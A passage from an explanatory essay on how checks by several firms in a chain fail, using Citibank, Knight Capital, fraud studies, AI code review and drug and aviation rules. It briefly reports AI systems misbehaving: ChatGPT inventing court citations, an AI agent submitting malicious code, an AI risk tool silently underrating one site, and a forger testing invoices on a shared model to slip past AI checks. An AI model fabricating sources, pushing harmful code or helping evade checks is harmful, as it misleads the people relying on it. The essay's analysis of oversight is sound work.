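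Someone who compared the outgoing total with the statements sent to the lenders would have seen that something was wrong, even without understanding the boxes. The statements showed only the interest due, and the amounts wired were more than 100 times larger. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have helped much less.

#### Recipients who gained from the error

The lenders were in a good position to notice the mistake. They had the statements, and Revlon had to give three days' notice before repaying the loan early. Citibank had to pass that notice on to them. But the lenders stood to gain from the error if the law let them keep the money. Choate (2022), a law firm, reports that lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, while others refused to return more than $500 million.

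People who receive money by mistake usually have to give it back, as appeal judge Park (2022) explains in *In re*, a separate opinion in the case. But New York law makes an exception for some creditors who receive money they were owed. In February 2021 a district court applied this exception and let the lenders keep the money.

The appeals court vacated that decision in September 2022. The judges found that the debt wasn't yet due and that the payment was unusual enough to put the lenders on notice of a mistake, according to *2nd Circ Gives Citi Win in 500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022), a news report on the website of Citibank's lawyers, Mayer Brown. Under this ruling, lenders can't profit by ignoring obvious signs of an error, so they have more reason to call the bank. Citibank had settled with all ten remaining lenders by mid-December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August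 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

The error was closer to a gain than a loss for the lenders who refused to return the money. A firm that benefits from an error may have less reason to check for it than a firm with no stake. American mortgage lenders that sold their loans to investors before 2008 also had less reason to check borrowers' finances, because the investors would bear much of the loss from a default.

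Citibank could identify everyone who had its money, and it had more than two years to pursue them. Bangladesh Bank's $81 million had disappeared into casinos before anyone could recover it. A check after payment is still useful when the recipient is known and solvent, but it is much less useful against a thief.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of an error that lasted about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out its findings in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

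Knight used an automatic router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In late July 2012 it installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers because a technician missed one. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that signaled to the old code that an order was complete, and it hadn't tested the code again.

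On August 1, the new instructions activated the old code on the eighth server. The code kept sending small orders without detecting that the original orders were complete. Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it still had to obtain.

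Knight checked customers' orders before they reached the router, but that check couldn't catch errors that arose in the router, and Knight had no adequate check on the orders the router sent out. Knight also didn't require a second technician to review the code installation. A reviewer who compared the eight servers might have found the missing code days before trading began.

#### No time for anyone to intervene

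Knight made about 1,500 trades a second and lost roughly $10 million a minute while the error lasted. If an employee at an exchange had taken ten minutes to notice the pattern, reach the right person at Knight and persuade them to shut down the router, Knight would still have lost about $100 million, assuming losses grew at a steady rate. Employees at ten exchanges might have reacted slightly sooner, but they would still have needed time to contact Knight.

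The product formula leaves this out because it assumes that every item waits for its reviewer. A pharmacist can hold a prescription while calling the doctor, but Knight's orders and the five payments from Bangladesh Bank's account went ahead without waiting for review. For errors this fast, the number of reviewers matters less than whether anyone checks the work before it moves on.

During the error, Knight's own senior employees saw a large volume of shares building up in one account after the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, and in heavy trading its figures were late and inaccurate. It didn't display the account's limit or sound an alarm. The account had a limit of $2 million of shares, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it.

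From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent 97 emails about a router error to a group of its employees, but to nobody at another firm. Trading began at 9:30, so the employees had almost an hour and a half to act before the market opened, about twice as long as the faulty trading later lasted. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Other traders had little reason to raise the alarm, because a trader who thinks someone is overpaying may simply sell to them. Knight's trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, and some traders got better prices than they otherwise would have.

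Knight's managers more likely underestimated the risk than ignored it because the losses would fall on others. Knight's losses pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, the Los Angeles Times reports in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Other traders were affected too, but Knight's own losses were easily large enough to justify a second technician.

#### Trading under a broker's name

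Some brokers have given clients unfiltered market access, which lets them send orders directly to an exchange under the broker's identifier without the broker checking them first. The exchange sees the broker's identifier on each order, much as the New York Fed saw valid credentials, and may assume that the broker has checked the order. The client's mistakes then reach the market without that check.

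Brokers have a reason to skip this check even if it costs them little. It delays each order slightly, so a client who competes on speed may prefer a broker that doesn't check. A careful broker could lose business in the same way as a milk station that tests more strictly than its rival. A broker that reviews trades only afterward has the same problem as Knight's staff, who could see the error but could not stop it in time.

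An unchecked order can harm the broker, other traders and the wider market, but the broker gives full weight only to the harm to itself. Since 2011 an SEC rule has required brokers with market access to have controls that prevent mistaken orders from reaching the market. Knight was already subject to this rule when its router failed. The error arose in Knight's own system rather than in a client's orders, so it was not a case of unfiltered access.

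### Who detects fraud?

These cases became famous because of the large sums involved, so they can't show how often other firms catch problems. Two broader collections of fraud cases suggest that outsiders make a substantial share of the discoveries, but neither measures how many frauds outsiders miss.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They concluded that detection depends on many kinds of people, including employees, journalists and industry regulators, rather than mainly on investors, auditors and the SEC. In a 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues gave these shares:

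| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
| Media | 14% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| SEC | 6% |

The remaining 31% covers everyone else, including any customers and suppliers. People whose job included looking for fraud revealed 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on auditing and company accounts, and slightly more than half afterward. Formal checks seem to have improved, but simply comparing two periods can't prove that the law was the reason.

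Many of the discoveries came from people who, like the wholesaler's clerk, got their information through other work. Dyck and colleagues explain this pattern partly by access to information and partly by rewards. They found that financial rewards for exposing fraud against the government increased detection without producing more frivolous lawsuits. Gains in reputation were generally a weak incentive, except for journalists.

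#### Tips from customers and vendors

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a more recent survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common source. Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%.

Customers and vendors therefore helped reveal up to 14% of all the frauds, about as many as internal audit. The share may be slightly lower because some cases had tips from more than one source. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), tips also revealed 43% of the frauds, and customers and vendors provided the same shares of the tips.

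A tip is usually weaker than a checkpoint because it often arrives after the money is gone. The typical fraud in the 2026 survey lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and 56% of the organizations recovered nothing. A customer who reports a false invoice may end a long-running fraud, but too late to prevent the earlier payments.

The survey also provides little evidence about small frauds, unsolved ones or those that nobody noticed. ACFE asked fraud examiners to describe the largest case each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The cases had to involve people defrauding their own employer, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE could use fewer than a quarter of the 10,276 responses.

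The study of large American companies also leaves out undetected frauds, along with small firms. It may also understate the role of suppliers and customers. If a supplier tells a journalist about a fraud and the journalist publishes the story, the media may get the credit.

The shares also don't show how much protection an outsider's check provides, because each share depends on how many frauds everyone else catches. If the organizations in the ACFE survey had had no internal auditors, and the frauds those auditors found had stayed hidden, customers and vendors would have made about 16% of the discoveries instead of 14%, without catching any more frauds.

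Neither collection covers honest mistakes like those at Citibank and Knight, or thefts by outsiders like the one at Bangladesh Bank.

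## What changes when AI replaces the human reviewers?

AI makes checks cheaper, so a firm that couldn't afford a reviewer may now be able to check every item, which tends to reduce the number of errors that get through. But AI also lets people produce more work, which leaves the remaining human reviewers less time for each item. And if several firms buy similar AI systems, their checks may miss the same errors. Both effects tend to let more errors through.

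### Cheaper checks

In the five-firm example, a human check costs $5 per item and three firms keep one, so 80 errors per million items escape. Suppose an AI check also catches 80% of errors but costs five cents, and the firms' AI checks miss errors independently. A fifth check is worth about 26 cents per item to the firm that pays for it, so all five firms check and only 3.2 errors per million items escape.

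A cheap check can also replace a better one. Suppose the AI catches only 60% of errors. All five firms still adopt it, and their five checks together let through 102 errors per million. A human reviewer would then save their own firm only $1.64 per item but cost $5, so no firm keeps one.

Escaped errors rise from 80 to 102 per million, but the firms' combined cost of checks and errors falls from $23 to about $10.50 per item. A single owner of all five firms would keep one human reviewer alongside the five AI checks. That would let through about 20 errors per million and cost about $7.30 per item.

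### More work for the same reviewers

Suppose all five firms keep their human reviewers, but AI doubles the number of items and nobody hires more staff. If effort depends on the time spent per item, the effort formula from Varian's total-effort case implies that each reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to about 55%. Escaped errors rise from 3.2 to 179 per million items, and because there are twice as many items, the total is about 112 times as high. Real reviewers' catch rates might fall less if they can save time on items that are easy to judge.

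*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that went through such a change. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI. The researchers analyzed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague usually reviews before it goes into the product.

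| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, or about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The number that received written comments grew by about two-thirds, so reviewers were doing more careful work in total but could not keep up.

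Reviews seem to have become less thorough because reviewers had more work, rather than because they placed special trust in AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labeled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to being merged into the product.

The company's quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that such measures miss many defects and failures. Someone also has to notice an error before it can be reversed. The company sells its software to other businesses, so some of the errors it missed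 would have reached those businesses' staff, from whom the study had no data.

The company had unlimited AI budgets and an ambitious target, so other firms may have changed less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects, where the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Human review was less common for AI-written pull requests, by a median of about eight percentage points. But the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

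Some firms have removed human review on purpose. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that StrongDM, a software company, gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." A customer who hadn't seen that instruction might reasonably assume that someone at StrongDM had read the code.

### When firms use similar models

Five AI checks miss many more errors than the product formula predicts if the AI systems tend to miss the same ones. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports a test of 15 leading language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, on 480 questions. All 15 models got the same 16 questions wrong, or 3.3%, though the true rate could be from about 2% to 5%. The observed rate was far higher than expected from how often pairs of models were wrong together, and this remained true when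 the researchers included only one model from each provider.

Suppose each firm in the example uses a different model that catches 80% of errors, but 3.3% of errors get past every model. About 335 errors per million then escape all five checks, and a sixth model would catch almost none of them. If all five firms use the same model and it returns the same result at every check, 2,000 per million escape, the same as with a single check.

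| Checks, each catching 80% of errors | Escaped errors per million |
|---|---|
| Three human reviewers with independent misses | 80 |
| Five AI checks with independent misses | 3.2 |
| Five different models, all missing the same 3.3% of errors | 335 |
| Five copies of one model | 2,000 |
| Five copies of one model and one human reviewer | 400 |

The figure of 335 comes from test questions rather than faulty invoices or wrong doses, so it is not a forecast, but it illustrates how a firm could underestimate the value of a human reviewer. If the firm believes that the five models miss errors independently, it will calculate that a reviewer saves only five cents per item. If 3.3% of errors get past all five models and the reviewer catches 80% of those, the reviewer saves about $5.35 per item, slightly more than the $5 cost. If the firm uses five copies of one model instead, the reviewer saves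 $32 per item.

Buying models from different developers helps only to some extent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to share errors when they came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. Five firms that each choose one of the most accurate models may therefore have checks that miss many of the same problems.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined AI models that judge which of two answers is better. Two models that differed only in the random numbers used in training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In the five-firm example, 400 errors per million would get past two checks if the checks were independent, about 780 if their errors had a correlation of 0.24, and about 1,000 if they were as correlated as the models that differed only in their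 random numbers.

The way firms combine AI checks also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If firms in a supply chain let any one of 15 models stop an item, a single correct model could catch a problem the others missed, but the firms would also have to deal with many false alarms.

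A shared model also helps a forger. If the firms use a model that anyone can buy, the forger can test invoices on their own copy and send only one that passes. None of the firms would see the failed attempts, and an invoice that passes one firm's check would probably pass the others' too.

### An AI system shared by a supplier and a manufacturer

Some manufacturers share their AI inspection systems with their suppliers. *Quality management in supply chain* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this choice with one supplier and one manufacturer. The supplier inspects products first, and the manufacturer inspects them again before sale. The manufacturer decides whether to buy AI, how accurate to make it, and whether to offer it to the supplier, who can refuse.

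The manufacturer weighs the cost of better AI against its losses when customers return defective products. If only the manufacturer uses AI, it chooses to catch this share of the defects that reach it:

AI catch rate = (1 − s) × A / λ

Here s is the share of defects that the supplier catches by traditional inspection, and A is what the manufacturer would lose if nobody caught any defects. An AI system with catch rate x costs λx²/2 plus a fixed amount, so each improvement costs more than the last. If both firms use the AI, the manufacturer also pays k × x to set it up at the supplier, and chooses

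AI catch rate = (2A − k) / (2A + λ)

Suppose A is $800,000, λ is $1 million and k is $100,000. If the supplier catches 20% of defects, the manufacturer buys an AI that catches 64% of the rest, and 28.8% of all defects reach customers. If the supplier catches 50%, the manufacturer buys an AI that catches only 40% of the rest, and 30% reach customers. In this extreme case of strategic substitutes, better inspection by the supplier slightly lowers the quality of what customers receive, because the manufacturer's weaker AI more than cancels the supplier's improvement.

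When the firms share the AI, the manufacturer chooses a catch rate of about 58%, lower than the 64% it would choose if it used the AI alone and the supplier caught 20%. Pei and colleagues show that sharing can reduce the manufacturer's investment in this way, particularly when setting up the supplier's system is expensive. With two inspections that each catch 58%, about 18% of defects reach customers in the model, down from 28.8% when only the manufacturer uses the AI.

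That prediction comes from multiplying the two firms' miss rates, which treats their misses as independent even though both firms use the same AI. If the AI missed the same defects both times, about 42% would reach customers, considerably more than when the supplier inspected by hand. The actual share is probably between 18% and 42%. It could be below 42% because the supplier's camera may photograph a part from another angle, and because some damage happens only after the supplier's inspection.

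Pei and colleagues also find that a manufacturer may reject an AI that is cheaper and more accurate than its human inspectors. This can happen when the supplier's inspection is moderately good, because the AI then prevents too few returns to cover its cost. But the model takes the supplier's defect rate and the accuracy of its traditional inspection as given, so it can't show whether a supplier would make more defective products, or inspect them less carefully, if it knew an AI would check them later.

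### Verification as a public good

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that when one firm works out how to verify what its AI agents do, it creates tools, precedents and safety knowledge that make it easier for other firms to check AI's work. That would make verification partly a public good, because it also benefits people who did not pay for it.

In their model, many firms use AI agents, and each chooses how much effort to put into verification. Their total effort V raises s, the share of AI work that people can afford to check. The harm from unchecked work is

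harm = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

L is the amount of work that AI agents do, and τ measures how closely the agents do what people want, with 1 meaning perfectly. Each firm bears a fraction h of the harm and adds effort until

cost of a little more effort = h × (1 − τ) × L × s′(V)

where s′(V) is the increase in s from a little more total effort. A planner who cared about everyone would set h to 1. Because each extra bit of effort costs more than the last, a firm with a smaller h stops sooner. For example, if the cost of extra effort rises in proportion to the effort already made and s′(V) is constant, a firm that bears a fifth of the harm makes a fifth of the ideal effort. If it bears none of the harm, it makes no effort at all.

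The result depends mainly on the assumption that firms bear less than the full harm (h < 1). Catalini and colleagues give reasons to expect this, such as weak enforcement and harm that is spread out or delayed, but they do not estimate h for any industry. If contracts and courts made firms bear the full harm, the model would predict no shortage of verification. That would be hard to achieve, because a firm that pays for all the harm its own agents cause still gains nothing when its tools prevent harm by another firm's agents.

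They also warn against using AI to verify AI. It lowers the cost of checking, so firms appear to verify more of their work, but the agent and its checker may share blind spots. Their model represents this with a penalty that speeds up AI's drift away from what people want. The tests of language models support the idea of shared blind spots, but the size of the penalty is an assumption.

Catalini and colleagues describe another problem that could make removed checks hard to restore. People learn to review work partly by doing it, so when AI takes over junior jobs, fewer people gain the experience needed to review it well. In the model, the cost of a human check doubles if the stock of experience halves. In the five-firm example with human reviewers, raising the cost of each check from $5 to $10 would leave two checks instead of three, and escaped errors would rise from 80 to 400 per million.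 The model also allows for simulated practice, which could replace some of the lost experience.

Firms can also pay for too much verification. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller and a buyer who trade through AI agents. The seller can pay for evidence about how its agent set a price, which may save the buyer an inspection. The seller provides too little evidence if it ignores that saving, but may provide too much if the evidence helps it charge the buyer more. Xie also distinguishes proof that an agent followed its rule from proof that a product is worth the price. A buyer with only the first proof may still need to inspect the product.

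### Could AI checks be better than human ones?

Human reviewers get tired and tend to defer to colleagues who have already signed, so each one may catch fewer than the assumed 80% of errors. If three reviewers become lax and each catches only 55%, about 910 errors per million escape. An AI check that catches 95% would let through 500, even if all five firms used the same model and the other four checks caught nothing more. If the AI caught only 90%, it would let through 1,000, slightly more than the lax reviewers.

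AI can also check items that no person would have looked at. Many firms inspect only a sample because inspectors are expensive. An inspector who catches 80% of defects but sees only a quarter of the products catches 20% of all defects. An AI that examines every product and catches half of the defects finds two and a half times as many.

Pei and colleagues cite a report that AI inspection at the American manufacturer GE found 150% more defects than human inspectors did. If both examined the same parts, the inspectors must have missed at least 60% of the defects. Pei and colleagues also cite a 25% drop in server defects at the computer company Hewlett Packard Enterprise after it introduced AI inspection. Neither figure comes from a controlled comparison by the researchers. Finding more defects is also less impressive if the AI rejects many good parts.

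Firms may do best to keep a few reviewers for the errors that AI has trouble detecting. These reviewers would need to work without seeing the AI's verdict, since people may search less effectively after a machine has checked. They would also need to check some items the AI approved, because reviewing only the flagged items can reduce false alarms but can't catch anything the AI missed.

### Checks by people outside the firm

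When a firm relies on AI, people outside the firm may still catch the errors. In a 2023 lawsuit in New York against the airline Avianca, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the court, and the judge later fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check citations, because exposing a false one weakens the other side's case. The lenders who received Citibank's mistaken payment had a reason not to point out the error, because they stood to gain by keeping the money.

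The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an open-source maintainer, someone who decides which changes a project accepts, had rejected malicious code from an AI agent. Such cases show that outside checks can still work, but they don't show how often.

None of these studies measured how many more errors reached other firms after a company removed its human checks. He et al. came closest, because they followed one company as people reviewed a smaller share of its code. To measure the effect on the supply chain, they would also have needed fault records from the company's customers from before and after the change.

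## What keeps shared checks in place?

Liability can help when a firm drops a check because others bear most of the loss. Liability does less when a firm wrongly assumes its partners are still checking, because that firm mainly lacks information. A broker that would lose customers by screening their orders needs a rule that binds its rivals too.

### Making firms pay for escaped errors

In the five-firm example with independent checks, separate firms keep three checks because each counts only its own fifth of the $100,000 loss when an error escapes. Charging each firm the full $100,000 would restore the fourth check and cut escaped errors from 80 per million to 16.

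The extra charge is $80,000 per firm, or $400,000 for each escaped error. This money has to leave the chain, for example as a fine, because a firm that receives compensation for errors has less reason to prevent them.

Varian shows that fining one party is enough when efforts add up. The party to fine is the one that can reduce failures most cheaply, and the fine should equal the other party's loss. If party 1 gains v₁ when the system works and the other gains v₂, party 1 chooses its effort x₁ to maximize

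v₁ × P − v₂ × (1 − P) − c₁ × x₁

where P is the chance that the system works and c₁ is the cost of a unit of effort. It stops adding effort when

(v₁ + v₂) × P′ = c₁

which is also the best stopping point for the two parties together. The other party makes no effort, and that is efficient too, because its effort would have cost more.

In the five-firm example, if one firm faces an $80,000 fine but can run only one check, it runs that check, two other firms run one each, and the total stays at three. If it can hire more reviewers, it runs all four checks and the other firms run none. But four reviewers with the same employer and training are more likely to miss the same errors, and a firm at the start of the chain can't catch mistakes that others make later.

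A fine on one party fails when every party has to be careful. A vaccine stays usable only if both the trucking company and the clinic keep it cold. If the trucking company had to pay for every spoiled dose, the clinic would lose nothing by leaving its refrigerator open. Varian's solution is a negligence rule. A court sets a standard of care x*, the level that is best for both parties together:

(v₁ + v₂) × P′(x*) = c₁ + c₂

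Under a negligence rule, a party pays for the other's loss only if it falls short of the standard. Below the standard, the trucking company gains more than c₁ + c₂ from another unit of effort that costs it only c₁, so it keeps improving. It has no reason to go beyond the standard, because the clinic won't. Varian notes that a negligence rule also works when the parties' efforts add together.

But a court can apply the rule only if it can tell how careful each firm was, and records are poor evidence of that. At the children's hospital where only 1% of the required double checks were independent, a court that relied on signatures would have concluded that almost all the nurses were careful.

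#### Bankruptcy, tracing and borders

The fourth check is worth its $5 only to a firm that expects to pay at least $78,125 for an error that gets past the other checks. A firm that would go bankrupt before paying that much will drop the fourth check. AOG Technics sold engine parts with false certificates, and its entire revenue from them would have covered less than 18% of the losses it caused.

Someone also has to trace the error. In a 2002 policy brief with the economist Peter Orszag, Kunreuther and Heal point out that the bomb on Pan Am flight 103 was in a container of transferred bags, and that investigators needed considerable forensic work to identify the right one. If investigators can trace only half of all errors, a firm deciding whether to check faces an average charge of $50,000 per error, even if the stated charge is $100,000. Doubling the charge would correct for this but would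 also bankrupt more firms.

Borders make both problems worse. The glycerine that poisoned patients in Panama had passed through traders in China and Spain. A court can order a foreign company to pay, but courts in that company's country usually have to enforce the order.

Kunreuther and Heal therefore prefer to combine regulation with insurance and private inspection. An insurer sends inspectors to the firms it covers, and firms that pass pay lower premiums. Regulators can then concentrate on uninspected firms. Officials in Delaware and Pennsylvania tested the approach with insurers and chemical plants. The brief calls the results encouraging but gives no figures. An insurer has good reason to look for dangers that would lead to a claim, but less reason to care about errors that its client passes on undetected.

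### Checks required by law

A legal requirement to check applies before anything goes wrong, so it doesn't depend on tracing an error afterward. It also protects careful firms from losing business to careless rivals. But if it covers only part of a chain, other firms may respond by checking less. In the five-firm example, a regulator who wants four checks has to require checks from four firms.

| Requirement | Who must check | What they must do |
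|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5, US | The broker whose identifier is on the order | Screen each order before it reaches the market |
| FDA ingredient testing, US | The manufacturer of the finished medicine | Test the identity of each shipment of each lot before using it |
| Batch certification, EU | A qualified person working for the manufacturer or importer | Certify each batch before it goes on sale |
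| Required inspection items, US | An authorized inspector who did not do the work | Inspect critical repairs before the plane flies |

#### Orders on the stock market

Brokers had to comply with Rule 15c3-5 from July 2011. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), some brokers that gave customers direct access to the market relied only on the customers' assurances that they had their own controls. The agency calculated that if a faulty program sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, a two-minute delay in noticing the fault would let through $720 million in orders.

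The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or look like mistakes. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over them, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify that they comply. It can hand specific controls to a customer only if the customer is also a registered broker and is better placed to apply them. The National Law Review reports that SEC staff later added that such a customer must not be trading for its own account.

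Software can do all of this screening, so the rule preserves a check, but not necessarily a human one. That is reasonable when a person would be too slow. People still make some decisions, such as when a trader has to decide whether to release an order the software has held.

The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's router failed, so the requirement alone was not enough. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists other ways firms fall short. Some leave certain types of order out of their controls or set unreasonable limits. Others use a vendor's software without understanding how it works. If many brokers buy the same software, they may also miss the same faulty orders. FINRA's suggested practices include training traders on when to release held orders.

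In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing several other trading rules. *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists changes to Rule 15c3-5 among the amendments needed to remove references to those rules. These changes appear to leave the rule's screening requirement in place.

#### Ingredients that may contain poison

In 1937, a medicine that contained diethylene glycol killed 107 people, and Congress responded with a law that requires companies to show that a drug is safe before they sell it. The FDA's *Testing of Glycerin, Propylene Glycol, Maltitol Solution, Hydrogenated Starch Hydrolysate, Sorbitol Solution* (2023) explains how the current rules apply to high-risk ingredients. The agency revised this guidance after contaminated syrups in at least seven countries killed more than 300 people.

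A manufacturer must test samples from each shipment of each lot before using the ingredient, and the testing must be able to detect the poison. For glycerin, an infrared test can confirm that a sample is glycerin but can't detect diethylene glycol, so the manufacturer must also use gas chromatography, which separates the chemicals in a sample. The sample must meet the usual 0.1% limit for diethylene glycol. Because the manufacturer runs this test or pays a laboratory to do so, the result doesn't depend on the supplier's certificate.

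The FDA recommends sampling every container but does not require it. Sampling only some can miss contamination, which can vary widely from drum to drum. If one of ten drums is contaminated and the manufacturer samples three at random, it will miss the contaminated one 70% of the time. The agency also recommends that manufacturers know who originally made an ingredient, which would have helped in Panama, where traders had replaced the maker's name.

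Some companies still don't test properly. In *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter to a Michigan company, FDA cited inadequate identity tests and reliance on suppliers' certificates that the company had not verified. FDA also told the owner that she was responsible for the quality of her drugs whatever her contracts with other companies said, so a manufacturer can't sign this duty away.

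Warning letters have cited failures to test ingredients significantly more often since 2023, according to *Testing for ethylene glycol, diethylene glycol and methanol*, an article on a website about medicines manufacturing. The increase could mean that companies are testing less or that inspectors are looking harder.

#### The qualified person

In the European Union, a medicine can't go on sale until a qualified person has certified its batch. The role dates from a 1975 directive, and the main rules are now in Directive 2001/83/EC. A qualified person must have suitable scientific training and experience, and can face suspension for neglecting the job. This gives one named individual a stake in the check, somewhat like the individual feedback that stopped people loafing in the laboratory.

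The certificate also lets member states skip repeat tests on a batch that has already passed in another member state. Batches from outside the EU generally need a full analysis after import, unless the EU has a suitable agreement with the exporting country. Relying on one check saves Europe money, but a mistake in that check can affect patients in many countries.

The qualified person can't watch every step, so they have to rely on test results, batch records and audits, some from other firms, and may struggle to detect a convincing false record. They also usually work for the company that wants to sell the batch, although the threat of losing their position gives them a reason to refuse.

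#### Inspections that a mechanic can't do alone

The FAA requires airlines to list the maintenance tasks that could endanger a plane if done badly or with the wrong parts, which are called required inspection items. The person who did the work can't inspect it, and the inspector must have suitable training and authorization. Only a supervisor in the inspection unit, or a manager in charge of both inspection and maintenance, can overrule the inspector, so a manager who runs only maintenance can't do so to get a plane back in service.

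An airline remains responsible for these inspections even when it sends its planes to another firm's repair shop. The rules were written for inspections by qualified people, so an airline could use AI to help an inspector examine a photograph, but it couldn't simply let the software sign off instead of the inspector.

This rule requires no second inspection for a task that isn't on the list. An inspector also has to know that the work took place. At Boeing's factory, where manufacturing rules applied rather than these airline rules, nobody inspected the door plug because nobody had recorded its removal.

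### Can AI do a required check?

Purolea used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and production records. When FDA inspectors told the owner that the law required her to validate her manufacturing process before selling the drugs, she replied that the AI agent had never told her so. The FDA wrote to the company that if it resumed production, an authorized person in its quality unit would have to review and clear anything an AI agent produced for this kind of work.

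National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) focuses on how much review is enough. If less review were required as an AI system proved more reliable, companies would have a reason to improve their systems. Without clear guidance, quality staff who could be blamed for a violation have little reason to review less. They may also get worse at reviewing, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

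Europe's proposed rules are more detailed. *Annex 22*, published by PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, is a draft addition to the EU's manufacturing guidelines. It would allow AI in critical work only if the model stops learning once in use and always gives the same output for the same input. It would limit generative AI and large language models to less critical work, with a qualified person responsible for the results.

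A company would also have to show that a model performs at least as well as the process it replaces. That would require measuring how well its human reviewers perform, which many companies may never have done. If the company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it would have to monitor that person's performance too.

People who review decisions one at a time can miss a pattern. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A European drug company used AI to rate the risk of problems at its factories, and its quality team approved each rating. Months later, a review found that the AI had never rated a problem at one site as high risk, although each rating had looked reasonable on its own. The AI had learned from a factory that made sterile products,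 and it gave low or medium ratings when it didn't find words such as "sterile", but this site did packaging. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

The draft's performance requirement has another gap, because it compares a model with the process it replaces, not with checks at other firms. Five firms could each replace a reviewer with an equally accurate AI and meet the requirement, but if they all chose the same model, many more errors would go uncaught than before.

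The rules may change before they take effect. The 2025 consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many stakeholders opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies and wanted the rules to depend on how the AI is used and how much harm it could do. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) held a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing the restriction. Drapeau's *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026) argues that the ban may not survive. In February, EMA expected to finish the annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the publication date. The annex was still a draft in early November.

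### Telling partners before a check disappears

Companies often agree to tell a direct customer before they change a material or a manufacturing process. They could extend these agreements to cover removing a reviewer. A broader duty would require them to warn every firm in the chain that relies on the reviewer. This proposal follows from the five-firm example and is not standard practice.

Requiring firms to announce their plans and act one at a time prevents them from all dropping their checks at once in the belief that the others will keep theirs. But it doesn't restore the fourth check, and some firms may use the information to free ride.

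Warnings from firms near the end of the chain are especially useful, because earlier firms see no change in their own work when a later check disappears.

Firms can't give notice before removing a check that nobody knows exists, such as the wholesaler's clerk querying strange orders. Before automating the job, the wholesaler could ask the clerk to record every query for a few months. This is also a proposal. It would cost little, but a few months of records may not include the rarest and most dangerous errors.

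#### Audits and blind tests

Many supply contracts already let a buyer audit its supplier. An audit can reveal that a laboratory has no equipment or that half the reviewers have left. It is less reliable for checking whether the remaining reviewers pay attention, and a supplier that knows the audit date can prepare.

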